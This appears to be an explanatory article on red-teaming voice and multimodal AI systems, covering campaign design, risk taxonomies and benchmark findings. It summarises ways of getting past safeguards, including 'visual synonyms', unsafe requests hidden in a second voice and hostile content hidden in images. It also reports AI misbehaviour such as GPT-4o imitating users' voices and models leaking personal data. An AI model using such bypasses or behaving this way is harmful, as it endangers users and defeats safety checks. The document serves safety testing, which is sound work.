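# Red-teaming voice and multimodal AI systems, and building risk taxonomies from what testers find

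## What red-teaming a voice or multimodal system involves

In red teaming, people or programs systematically try to make an AI system fail so that its developers can fix the failures. Developers adopted the practice from the armed forces and computer security. They apply it to text-only chatbots and to multimodal systems, which handle several kinds of input or output, such as speech, other sounds, images and video. A campaign is a single red-teaming effort with a defined target, scope, group of testers and period. The testers record each failure, and the developer sorts the failures into a list of risks to test for, train against and filter.

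In 2024 OpenAI asked outside testers to probe GPT-4o, a model that can take in and produce speech. They found that in rare cases it imitated the user's voice without being asked. In a recording that accompanies the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, GPT-4o bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice much like the tester's.

OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible messages from users, such as drivers in noisy cars or people who needed to cough. This correlation doesn't establish the cause, though live conversation does produce more turns than typing, and more of them are cut off or malformed. In response, OpenAI trained the model on replies in a few preset voices recorded with voice actors. It also added a separate classifier that compares the outgoing voice with the chosen preset while the model is generating audio,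 and blocks the reply if they differ. The model could still deviate from the preset voice, but in OpenAI's own tests the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision in English was 0.96, meaning about 4% of its alarms were false, and the company acknowledged that conversations in other languages might be cut off unnecessarily more often.

### How sound travels through a voice assistant

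The testers could find this failure because of how OpenAI had built GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes ChatGPT's earlier voice mode as a chain of three models, a design engineers call a cascade. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and text-to-speech (TTS) read the reply aloud. Only text passes between the parts of a cascade, so the language model receives no tone of voice or background noise and has no direct sign that several people are talking. It also can't laugh, sing or express emotion in its reply. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on speech modelling, notes that speaking rate is lost too. Replies were also slow, taking 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 as the language model and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

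These losses reduce some safety risks and increase others. A cascade with one fixed synthetic voice cannot imitate its user's voice, because the component that speaks never receives the user's audio. But the language model also cannot tell from the user's voice that the user is a child.

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, without text as the only link between them. In GPT-4o, a single neural network processes all inputs and outputs, and it replies in 320 milliseconds on average. Tone, accent and background noise reach the model, and it can vary its own voice, which makes voice imitation possible. Some designs fall between speech-to-speech models and cascades. *FireRedChat* (2025) describes a "semi-cascaded" assistant in which one model takes in audio directly and a separate text-to-speech component speaks the answer, so the user's tone reaches the model but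 the output voice is controlled separately. *DuplexCascade* (2026) reports that most deployed systems are still cascades.

A model that accepts audio may not use the sound beyond the words. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested four models that accept audio directly against cascades, including, for three of the models, a cascade built around the same underlying language model. When sorting news stories by topic, one of those three, Ultravox, agreed with its matched cascade almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. This is unsurprising for news, where the words carry all the relevant information. Tone should help more in recognizing emotion in dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, but the three models scored between 30% and 44% on that task, while the strongest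 cascade reached 52% from a transcript alone. The fourth model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, only matched that cascade.

A tester therefore cannot predict a model's behaviour from its design. But Billa's result does not mean testers can safely ignore the audio channel, because he measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, using four models that are no longer current and that produced text, not speech. A model could fail to recognise sadness in a speaker's voice and still be able to imitate that voice.

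Both of ChatGPT's earlier voice modes, the cascade and the one built on GPT-4o, worked in turns. The model started its reply only after a detector took a silence as the end of the user's turn. A full-duplex system takes in and produces audio at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) presents such a model, which can choose many times per second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call a tool. *DuplexCascade* shows that engineers can also make a cascade full-duplex by cutting the conversation into very short chunks, so a system can be full-duplex whether or not text links its parts.

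Full-duplex conversation adds timing problems, such as overlaps, hesitations and a murmured "mhmm" while the other party talks, which make the record of the conversation less certain. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate turns, so a server has to divide the overlapping speech into messages. The newest message stays provisional, and its text, timing and assigned speaker can change as more audio arrives. A safety check that depends on those messages could receive a sentence late or with the wrong speaker attached, and testers can try to cause either error.

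### What a transcript leaves out

The easiest way to check a voice system is to transcribe the conversation and run the text through existing filters. This works well for harms that lie in the words. OpenAI converted its text safety tests into speech and found that GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers about as reliably when requests were spoken as when they were typed. The web edition of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) puts the share of acceptable answers at 0.99 for text and 1.0 for audio; the PDF edition puts it at 0.95 and 0.93. But a synthetic voice read the requests, and OpenAI scored only transcripts of the replies, so a reply in the user's own voice would have passed if its words were acceptable.

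Billa offers a way to state the problem exactly. Let *A* be the audio, *T* its transcript and *Y* the correct label for the clip. The "acoustic surplus" is

I(*A*; *Y*) − I(*T*; *Y*),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. When the surplus is near zero, the transcript holds nearly everything that matters. He applies this to tasks such as topic and sarcasm detection, but *Y* could just as well be the answer to "does this clip break a rule?", and then there are clips for which the surplus is large.

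Some harms depend on the voice and the content together. A sexual remark in an adult's voice may break no rule, but the same words in a child's voice are a serious matter, even though the transcripts are identical. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) calls these harms compositional, though a plainer name is combined risk.

Other clips contain no words to transcribe. Kang and colleagues list screams of distress, sexual sounds and the noise of someone handling a weapon. These are audio-native risks, meaning that they come from the sound itself. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2024 footnote that it had not designed its safeguards against erotic and violent speech to cover moans, screams or gunshots, although it had some evidence that GPT-4o tended to refuse requests for sound effects.

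Images paired with text raise the same difficulty. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman at her front door and asks which street it shows. The photograph and the question are each harmless alone, but together they amount to a request to find out where a private person lives. A filter that checked them separately would likely allow both.

Suspicious sounds and words can also make acceptable input look like a violation. A siren may come from a film, and a teacher may need a word that a filter treats as a warning sign. Kang and colleagues deliberately collect these hard benign cases, which expose a system that blocks too much.

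### Benchmarks, models and systems

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring rule, so it can count only the failures its builders foresaw. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes human testing as most useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet and nobody knows the new system well enough to design one. Its example of a newly discovered risk is GPT-4o's voice imitation. After testers reported it, OpenAI could assemble audio samples and measure how often its classifier caught the problem.

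Ahmad and colleagues also separate the model, the trained algorithm, from the system, which combines one or more models with software, hardware, data inputs and an interface. With GPT-4o, for example, the model could still slip into the user's voice after the fix, but the system around it cut the conversation off. A test result therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the two was tested. Testers probed the GPT-Live models with no protections outside the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). Users also get system-level safeguards, which check both sides of the conversation as it unfolds and can redirect a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. OpenAI opened the model to outside developers in September 2026 with *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), so the same model can now be part of many different systems.

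In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the field focuses far too much on models. They want red teams to start before anyone builds the system, by asking questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all, and to examine the organisation and the users as well as the software. The criticism is relevant to voice systems, where a cough in a car can trigger a failure that no single-sentence test would include. But red-teaming in the full breadth they propose is hard to distinguish from general risk management.

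Risks also differ in where they enter. An input risk lies in what the user supplies, such as a recording of a politician uploaded to a voice-cloning service. An output risk lies in what the system produces, such as new speech in the politician's voice. A developer may have to guard against both, because a harmless input can lead to a bad output, as with the driver in the noisy car.

That driver also matters for the threat model, which is a statement of who might cause harm, to whom, with what access and with what resources. One threat model for GPT-4o's voice imitation is a fraudster who wants speech in a particular person's voice. The driver's case has no attacker, so a campaign planned only around fraudsters could easily miss it. A policy is a written rule about what the system may accept or produce, such as OpenAI's rule that GPT-4o should speak only in its preset voices.

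Each time a tester sees the rule broken, they record the failure as a finding, with its input, output, context and a severity rating. Ahmad and colleagues also ask testers to categorize the failure and explain the rating. The categories come from a risk taxonomy, an ordered set of defined risks used to label both findings and tests. The headings in the GPT-4o card include "unauthorized voice generation" and "speaker identification".

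A grader, which may be a person, a classifier or another model, then judges whether each output counts as a failure. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader counts as having produced the forbidden outcome. (Security papers often shorten this to ASR, which speech engineers also use for speech recognition.) Suppose testers try 200 times to make a model copy a voice. A grader that compares the voices counts 12 successes, a rate of 6%. A grader that reads transcripts of the same recordings counts none, because transcripts don't record how a voice sounds.

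### Where the practice came from

Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, with independent evaluators playing the attacker against classified systems. AI developers mostly inherited this last version. Majumdar and colleagues define AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in controlled conditions and together with the developer.

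OpenAI has used outside testers for its major releases since DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. Those testers got past the defences against sexual images with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch. Later campaigns covered image input in GPT-4 and then speech in GPT-4o, the latter with more than 100 outside testers. For GPT-Live in 2026, testing covered child-like voices, impersonation, speaker identification and distorted audio, among other things. OpenAI reports that the new models already followed its policy on voice cloning and impersonation in the early rounds. It prioritised further work on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

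## Planning the campaign: scope, testers, access and rounds

OpenAI could concentrate on sexual content and self-harm in its later work on GPT-Live because testers had started before the model had any safety training. Before testing begins, a developer has to decide when to start, which harms to look for, who the testers will be, which snapshot (a saved version of the model) they will talk to, and what their instructions will say. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair. A team without a Hindi speaker will miss failures in Hindi however carefully it records everything else, and a team that discovers a training flaw in the week of the launch has little time to fix it.

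### Turning a risk into a question

A heading such as "impersonation" gives a tester little guidance. Ahmad and colleagues recommend attaching a question to each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For a voice assistant, the question about impersonation might be whether a fraudster with a short recording of a young man could make the assistant phone the man's grandmother and ask her for money in his voice. From this question, the planner can tell that the campaign needs recordings of private people, permission to use them, and a tester who understands telephone fraud. The "or what" covers cases where no one is at fault, like that of the driver whose noisy car may have set off GPT-4o's voice imitation.

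Developers can choose the areas to test based on early test results, past trouble with the content rules and the uses they expect. The questions are starting hypotheses, and Ahmad and colleagues want testers to help rewrite them.

The right question also depends on where audio enters or leaves the system. Kang and colleagues built their audio safety benchmark around four situations. In the simplest, a user sends a recording to a language model, and the developer wants to know what content or requests the recording might contain.

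When a voice-cloning service screens a sample before copying the voice, it needs to know whose voice it is and whether that person agreed. The words hardly matter, since a recipe read aloud is as good a sample as a speech. Kang and colleagues suggest that such a service could run their sound detector alone, without transcription. But the detector's speaker labels cover only about 6,000 public figures, plus one label for children. The grandson is in neither group, so a campaign that tested only celebrities' voices could pass the service and still leave his grandmother exposed.

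With a text-to-speech service, the user supplies the text and the developer checks the finished speech before delivering it. Because the exact words are known, testers can concentrate on pairings of voice and text, such as a mayor's voice giving the wrong date for an election.

Testers of a live voice agent have to watch both sides of the conversation while it runs. Kang and colleagues expect forbidden words to be the main risk in voice chat. A full-duplex agent adds the risk of interruptions and of sentences assigned to the wrong speaker.

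### Choosing the testers

Ahmad and colleagues leave the first choice of areas to test to the developer's staff, who have seen the early results and know how they trained the model. Staff can also do work that trade secrets or the law make impractical for outsiders. Outside testers bring knowledge that the company lacks, such as expertise in medicine or a region's politics, and have less reason to hope that testing finds no problems. They may be individual experts, academic groups, specialist firms or members of the public competing for prizes.

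Outside testers have limited independence, since the developer usually picks and briefs them. Ahmad and colleagues also note that many outside experts have research or business interests, and that early access gives them a head start on their rivals. A tester who finds a new way around the safeguards has information an attacker would want, so the campaign needs rules on who may see the findings and when anyone may publish them.

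The questions a campaign is meant to answer should determine who tests the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misinformation and bias in pictures. Voice campaigns have another reason to recruit widely, because a spoken request, unlike a typed one, carries the tester's accent and age and the sound of the room. A team of thirty-year-old engineers in quiet offices would test only a narrow range of sound, however inventive their wording.

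### Which version, and through what

The same failure means different things in an unfinished model and in a released product. Ahmad and colleagues describe four types of access, ranging roughly from unfinished models to released products.

Testing a snapshot without safeguards shows the developer what the model will do before it is trained to refuse, while there is still time to change the training. But these snapshots are harder to use and less helpful, so testers may underestimate what the finished model can do. Engineers may also have to set them up specially, since they aren't standard products.

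Testers can probe the refusals of a model snapshot with partial safeguards while the developer can still change them. Their findings can guide further training and the first filters around the model, but don't show how the released system will behave.

Adding the system-level safeguards before release brings the test closer to the product and lets testers try to get past the filters. The setup may still lack safeguards that depend on real accounts, such as detecting repeated abuse and acting against the person responsible.

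Only the released product has everything in place, but a developer who waits to test it finds out about failures at the same time as its users.

A campaign that tests at only one level of access will leave something unexplained. If the full system blocks every attempt, for example, the model itself may still comply with the same requests, and the next developer to build on it without those filters would be exposed to that risk. Testing the same request at two levels of access shows the developer whether the model refused it or the filters blocked it.

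The interface also influences what testers find. OpenAI has given testers API access, the consumer product and special platforms that show several outputs side by side. With API access, a tester can send one recording to the model hundreds of times, which is the practical way to measure a rare failure. But scripted tests include a cough, a change of mind halfway through a sentence or a child taking over the phone only if someone has thought to add them. These things happen readily when people use the ordinary app, but they are harder to repeat there.

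### Open exploration or set tasks

Ahmad and colleagues report that when OpenAI is looking for new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them explore as they choose. More structured testing has a set area, threat model and format for reporting findings.

Practice elsewhere varies just as much. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways. In 2022, Anthropic asked people to "make the AI behave badly" and left the rest to their judgement. Meta's 2021 instructions listed and defined categories of harm. The instructions for a 2025 exercise involving the UK's AI Security Institute named a particular risk area and divided it into subcategories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

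To measure how much the wording matters, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers, including those three. They rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI model, acting as the tester, wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against each of five target models. Another model graded the answers, and 20,812 results were usable.

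On average, the attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad harm, 16.1% when they named a subtype, and 17.3% when they added one specific case. The pattern differed by type of harm. For physical harm, success fell steadily from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more detailed. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a well-known danger triggers refusals in a model with strong safeguards, while vaguer instructions let the attacker find another approach.

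Instructions with worked examples did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), and instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). Both results are weaker than the sample size suggests, because whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from. The comparison is therefore between small groups of documents that differ in many other ways. The testers were also AI models working in text, and a definition that a person would find useful might make such a model refuse.

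A campaign's scope, meaning the kinds of harm testers look for, may affect the result nearly as much as which model they test. Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. They conclude that a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions given to testers. That is slightly too strong, because a developer can still compare two snapshots tested under the same unpublished instructions, although an outsider can't make such a comparison between two companies.

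A reasonable compromise is to begin with open exploration, turn surprising findings into set tasks for the next round, and keep some time in every round for testers to explore freely.

### How OpenAI organised two voice campaigns

OpenAI had outside testers work on GPT-4o in four phases from early March to late June 2024. The testers came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and worked in fields including child safety, biometrics, linguistics, law, healthcare and persuasion. OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and attack the safeguards as it added them, particularly where speech was involved.

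| Phase | Testers | Version of GPT-4o | Input and output | Conversation and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early snapshots, still in development | Audio and text in; audio and text out | Single turns, internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Snapshots with early safeguards | Audio, images and text in; audio and text out | Single and multiple turns, internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Later snapshots and release candidates, with improved safeguards | Audio, images and text in; audio, images and text out | Multiple turns, internal tool |
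| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio and video in; audio out | Multiple turns in real time, iPhone app |

The numbers add up to 170, but some testers may well have taken part in several phases, so the number of separate people may be lower. OpenAI gives the total only as "more than 100".

A small group first tested single exchanges on a rough model, and by the last phase a much larger group was holding live conversations through the app that customers would use. Starting small avoided using weeks of a large team's time on a model snapshot that would soon be obsolete. But it also left real-time conversation in the product untested until the last phase, when the least time remained to fix any problems. Outside testers were still testing the version for other developers when OpenAI published its report in August.

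For GPT-Live, released in July 2026, OpenAI combined internal and external testers, again across languages. The first round came very early, on a model with no safety training, to establish a baseline. Two more rounds followed as the training improved. All three rounds were run without the system-level safeguards. Besides the voice risks, testers covered scams and manipulation, self-harm, and emotional reliance (a user's unhealthy dependence on the assistant).

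The early findings led OpenAI to prioritize sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and to treat voice cloning and impersonation as compliant by default. OpenAI says the later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust.

The baseline let OpenAI focus on where the model was failing, but it takes many attempts to justify dropping a risk because a round found no failures. Suppose testers try 50 times to make a model clone a voice, and it never does. If each independent attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>. That is still 5% when *p* is about 6%, so the model might clone a voice about once in every 17 attempts. Lowering that 6% to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success. Testers change tactics as they go, so this calculation is only a rough guide. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts its judgement was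 based on, and GPT-4o's voice imitation was a rare failure, which a small number of attempts could miss.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the training worked, so leaving out the outer safeguards made sense. But without a live filter, those rounds could not show whether one would act too late or flag the wrong speaker. OpenAI disclosed less about this campaign than about the one in 2024. Its account of GPT-Live doesn't give the number of testers, languages or countries, or describe the interface.

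### What Amazon and Google disclose

Amazon describes a different division of labour in *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), a report on models for text, images and video. It uses fixed benchmarks for requests that state a harmful aim openly, and red teaming for requests that disguise it. Trained data analysts and specialists inside the company developed more than 300 techniques and tried them singly and in combination. Some worked across input types, hiding hostile content in a harmless-looking picture. After each round, Amazon used the testers' reports on patterns of failure to guide the next stage of development.

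For outside help, Amazon turned to organisations rather than a large group of individuals. ActiveFence, an online safety firm, wrote over 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories. (Amazon describes ActiveFence as a team of more than 150 experts, though not all of them necessarily worked on Nova.) Deloitte examined biological risks, Nemesys Insights radiological and nuclear risks, and a research group at Carnegie Mellon University chemical risks. Giving each area to a specialist makes sense when the areas are separate, but voice risks often span several. For example, one contractor might test children's voices and another sexual remarks, and both could miss the harm that arises when the two are combined.

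Google is much briefer about voice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the model card for a system that holds live spoken conversations, reports "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities", testing by specialist teams and a safety review before release. It doesn't give the number of testers, languages or rounds, or say which safeguards were on. Google DeepMind (2026) used the same general wording in August for its Gemini 3.5 audio models.

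Someone planning a voice campaign can learn very little from the Flash Live card about how to organise one, but the card's brevity isn't evidence that Google's own campaign was small. The card refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the underlying model, for risks and safeguards. Google's longer report on an earlier family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), has whole sections on automated red teaming and external testing.

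### Testers' welfare and the law

Testers have to think like attackers and work with harmful material all day. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Hearing harmful material may be harder on testers than reading it. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o because it thought such speech might be more evocative or harmful than the same content in writing.

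Automation shifts the burden of disturbing material to reviewers but doesn't remove it. Feffer and colleagues used AI models to attack and to grade, but still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the results. A welfare plan should include the people who review recordings, because they may hear more of the worst material than any single tester.

Voice work raises an additional consent issue because someone could use a recording to clone a tester's voice. OpenAI used the range of voices and accents in its GPT-4o red-teaming data to build later tests. Reusing expensive recordings this way is sensible, but testers should know about it before they start, along with how long the company will keep their recordings.

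Outside researchers also need permission to attack someone else's model. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, got no reply, and did not test them.

The tightest legal limits concern sexual content involving children. In many countries it is a serious crime to make or possess sexual images of children. A successful test could produce such images, and doing it to test a model doesn't automatically make it lawful. The law on text and sound recordings varies more between countries, which complicates a campaign with testers and servers in several of them. Keeping the work inside the company may limit who sees the material, but it doesn't give employees immunity.

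A developer therefore needs legal advice before adding such a test to the plan, and should expect the lawyers to forbid some informative tests. Kang and colleagues included combinations of child voices and sexual content in their benchmark, but another developer can't treat that as permission to make its own. A cautious developer would test the parts separately. Staff can check whether a detector recognises children's voices by using recordings of children reading harmless sentences, made with their parents' consent. They can check the sexual-content filter with lawful recordings of adults. Because these tests don't include the combination that the rule covers, the developer has to infer how the system would handle it.

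### A plan for an invented assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a speech-to-speech assistant to answer its phones in English and Spanish. The assistant will give opening hours, explain medicine leaflets, take repeat orders and pass difficult calls to a pharmacist. The chain rents the model from a developer and adds its own filters, so it can't test a snapshot of the model that has had no safety training. The numbers below are illustrative.

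| Area | Risk of what, to whom, posed by whom or what | Who should test it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A former partner imitates a patient and learns which medicines she takes | Fraud investigator, domestic-abuse adviser |
| Wrong doses | A tired parent misstates a child's dose and the assistant confirms it | Pharmacists who speak both languages |
| Self-harm | A caller in distress asks about an overdose without saying why | Crisis-line worker, doctor |
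| Children | A child rings alone and the assistant treats the call as an adult's | Child-safety specialist |
| Voice imitation | A bad line makes the assistant answer in the caller's own voice | Speech engineer, callers of varied ages and accents |

Round one lasts two weeks. Eight testers talk to the model through an internal tool, with the chain's filters off and every call recorded. Their instructions describe the assistant and list the five areas, but let them choose their approach. The team then has two weeks to make changes.

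Round two brings in twenty testers for three weeks, with the filters on. Each tester works on tasks based on the first round's findings and has one day a week to explore freely. The team repeats the worst calls from round one with the filters off and on, to see whether to fix the model's instructions or the filter. An engineer sends 300 varied recordings of coughs, dropped words and poor connections to check for voice imitation. The team sets aside two more weeks for repairs.

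In round three, twenty testers call the real phone number for a week from kitchens, cars and busy streets. Half of them are new, because testers who have used the assistant for a month have learned how to talk to it. Some calls are ordinary, including awkward but legitimate questions about sexual health and strong painkillers, because the pharmacy assistant also fails if it hangs up on these callers.

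The chain pays testers by the hour, with no bonus for shocking results, and limits work on self-harm to two hours a day. A counsellor is available to testers and reviewers. Everyone signs a consent form that gives the date on which the chain will delete their voice recordings. Nobody tries to produce sexual content involving children. If any appears, the tester ends the call, makes no copies and rings the chain's lawyer, whose number is on the first page of the instructions.

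The chief pharmacist reads the findings after each round and has the authority to postpone the launch.

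## Probing with speech, sound and images, and recording what is found

Speech gives testers more to vary than typing, where they can change little except the words. On the phone to the pharmacy's assistant, a tester can ask for a repeat order in the same words as a child or an adult, calmly or in tears, in a quiet office or next to a running tap, and can talk over the reply. If the assistant keeps failing in one of these versions but not the others, the sound probably contributes to the failure. Testers learn most by changing one feature at a time and repeating each version, because a model may answer the same clip differently on a second try.

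### Who is speaking, how and where

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 22 tasks in English and Chinese, covering safety, fairness and privacy. In one tier, the request itself is harmful, and the model gets it both as text and as speech. In the other, the transcript is harmless, and the right reply depends on who is speaking, how they sound or what is going on around them. For instance, a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb, or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive off immediately.

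The researchers synthesised most of the speech and discarded clips that a speech recogniser transcribed with an error rate above 5%. They tested three open model families (Qwen3-Omni, Mimo-Audio and Kimi-Audio) and three closed models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the audio version of GPT-4o). A text model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the open-ended replies. On the tasks that needed the most judgement, its grades agreed well with those of two other models and three people (0.78 on a scale that corrects for chance).

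Moving a harmful request from text to speech had mixed effects, so a tester can't assume that speech makes a model either safer or less safe. Typed jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, did more damage than spoken ones, partly because the models gave longer and more detailed answers in text. Gemini 3 Pro leaked structured personal data and login credentials in 78% of cases in speech, compared with 24% in text, while the open models leaked slightly less in speech than in text.

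The results were more consistent when only the sound indicated danger. The table shows the percentage of replies in which a model acknowledged the cue by warning the speaker or refusing.

| Model | Child's voice | Agitated voice | Slurred speech | Child in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (audio) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.5 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning version | 18.5 | 1.3 | 25.9 | 49.3 |
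| Mimo-Audio, reasoning version | 2.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.3 | 20.0 | 40.3 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.5 | 16.3 | 76.1 | 42.5 |
| Safest text model, with the cue in words | 92.5 | 88.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GPT-4o's audio version answered all the children's requests directly. Most models reacted to slurred speech more often than to a child's voice, and least often to agitation.

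The last row is a control. The researchers put the cue into words, such as "The speaker is a child", and gave it to three text models, which nearly always took it into account. When the researchers asked the speech models about the sound itself, most could recognise the cues, especially a child's voice, far more often than they acted on them. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the norm and often detect the cue, but don't apply one to the other. That seems right, but stating in writing that the speaker is a child also hints that the child's age matters, and this hint may explain some of the gap between the text and speech models.

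A high score in the table isn't always good behaviour either, because a model that warned everyone about light bulbs would score 100%. Slurred speech can come from a stroke as well as from drink, and a caller with a speech disorder who wants help with a car may reasonably object to a lecture. A tester who tries the slurred voice should also try cases where the caller is sober and should get an ordinary answer.

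Sarcastic delivery is also worth trying, because it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A patient who says the new tablets are "working wonderfully" may be complaining about them. The safety tasks in *VoxSafeBench* cover agitated and slurred speech but not sarcasm, so its figures don't show how models handle sarcastic speakers.

Testers can also ask the model to change how it speaks. GPT-4o's testers got it to repeat false claims aloud and worried that an emphatic voice might make them more convincing. OpenAI ran a survey experiment on political opinions with more than 3,800 people. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. But the experiment didn't compare an emphatic voice with a flat one, so it doesn't show whether emphasis makes false claims more convincing.

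### Identity and accent

Testers can play a recording of someone speaking to check whether the model will identify a person by voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse unless the words give the answer. The model should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln when a random person reads it out, but decline to identify a celebrity reading a random sentence. Between an early version and the released one, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% and correct answers from 70% to 83%. Testers who tried only celebrity voices would have missed the released model's more common mistake, which was refusing to identify famous quotations.

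Models may also guess things about a speaker from their voice. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to say how intelligent someone sounded, and to answer cautiously when asked about an accent. It behaved as intended 84% of the time, up from 60% in the early version. In *VoxSafeBench*, most models rarely refused to infer sensitive traits from a voice, and their guesses were somewhat accurate. GPT-4o's audio version refused much more often than the others.

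The evidence on accent varies with what is tested. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with synthetic English speech based on 27 voices from a wide range of countries, and found no difference in whether it refused or complied. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested fairness with tasks in which two people give the same account and the model has to judge between them, for example on which is more likely to be a criminal. The fair response is to decline to choose. Gemini 3 Pro declined 97% of the time when written English stated which groups the two people belonged to, 90% when a voice read the same information aloud, and only 28% when it had to pick up the difference from the voices. GPT-4o's audio version declined 71% of the time with the spoken labels and 39% without them.

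GPT-4o may refuse dangerous requests equally often in any accent and still judge speakers by their accents when asked to compare them, so a red-teaming campaign needs both kinds of test.

### Background sounds, noise and interruption

A background sound may change what a good answer is, or it may only make the speech harder to understand. The child in the last column of the table changes the answer, since a frank reply to an adult's question about violent films is unsuitable when a child is in the room. Other people's conversation can also change it, by showing that a user asking about something private, such as a pregnancy, is not alone. In such cases, GPT-4o's audio version still answered directly 91.5% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro warned the user or put off answering 94.3% of the time.

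Testers can use sounds without words to check whether a system takes in anything beyond speech. In one *VoxSafeBench* task, the system must judge whether a recording that mixes a physics explanation with sexual moaning is suitable for teaching. On yes-or-no questions of this type, Gemini 3 Pro was right 66% of the time and the standard Qwen3-Omni 27%, which is worse than chance.

OpenAI observed that GPT-4o's safeguards seemed to weaken when the input audio was low quality or had background noise or echoes. The same seemed to happen when someone interrupted the model, whether on purpose or by accident. The company called its evidence "anecdotal", gave no counts, and listed this among the problems for which its protections were still at an early stage.

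An anecdote from a red team is a good reason to run a test. Here, an engineer can easily send the same request as a clean recording and with street noise behind it, then compare the refusals over many repetitions. *VoxSafeBench* makes a similar comparison in its privacy tasks, between clean speech and speech that varies in emotion, age, accent and background noise. The differences were small. Leaks of structured personal data rose from 78% to 81% for Gemini 3 Pro and fell from 61% to 58% for GPT-4o's audio version. This makes a large general effect less likely, but the result averages over many changes at once and doesn't show the effect of an echo or a bad line. OpenAI reports no separate result for the distorted audio that testers tried on GPT-Live.

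Wang, Liu and colleagues tested overlapping speech by hiding an unsafe request in a second voice behind a harmless one. When a model gave an unsafe answer, they tested it again with the hidden request alone. Gemini 3 Pro responded safely to 62% of those requests, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni to 78%. These percentages measure how many of the unsafe answers depended on the overlap, not how often the attack succeeded, so a model that gave very few unsafe answers could still have a high percentage.

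Testers of full-duplex systems can also vary timing by pausing in the middle of a request, speaking during a warning, or correcting themselves after the assistant has begun to answer. Failures to look for include a reply to half a sentence, a warning the caller never hears in full, and an action based on words the caller has just taken back. Little evidence on these failures has been published, and most of it is OpenAI's remark about interruptions to GPT-4o.

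### Sound paired with images and video

When an attack combines several inputs, it helps to ask first which of them would be harmful alone. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) sort 11,024 attacks on systems that generate video with sound this way. They call the harm composed if none of the inputs is harmful alone, diluted if some are, and full if all are. The photograph of the woman at her front door, with the question about her street, would be composed harm. A filter that examines each input separately can in principle catch diluted and full harm, but not composed harm.

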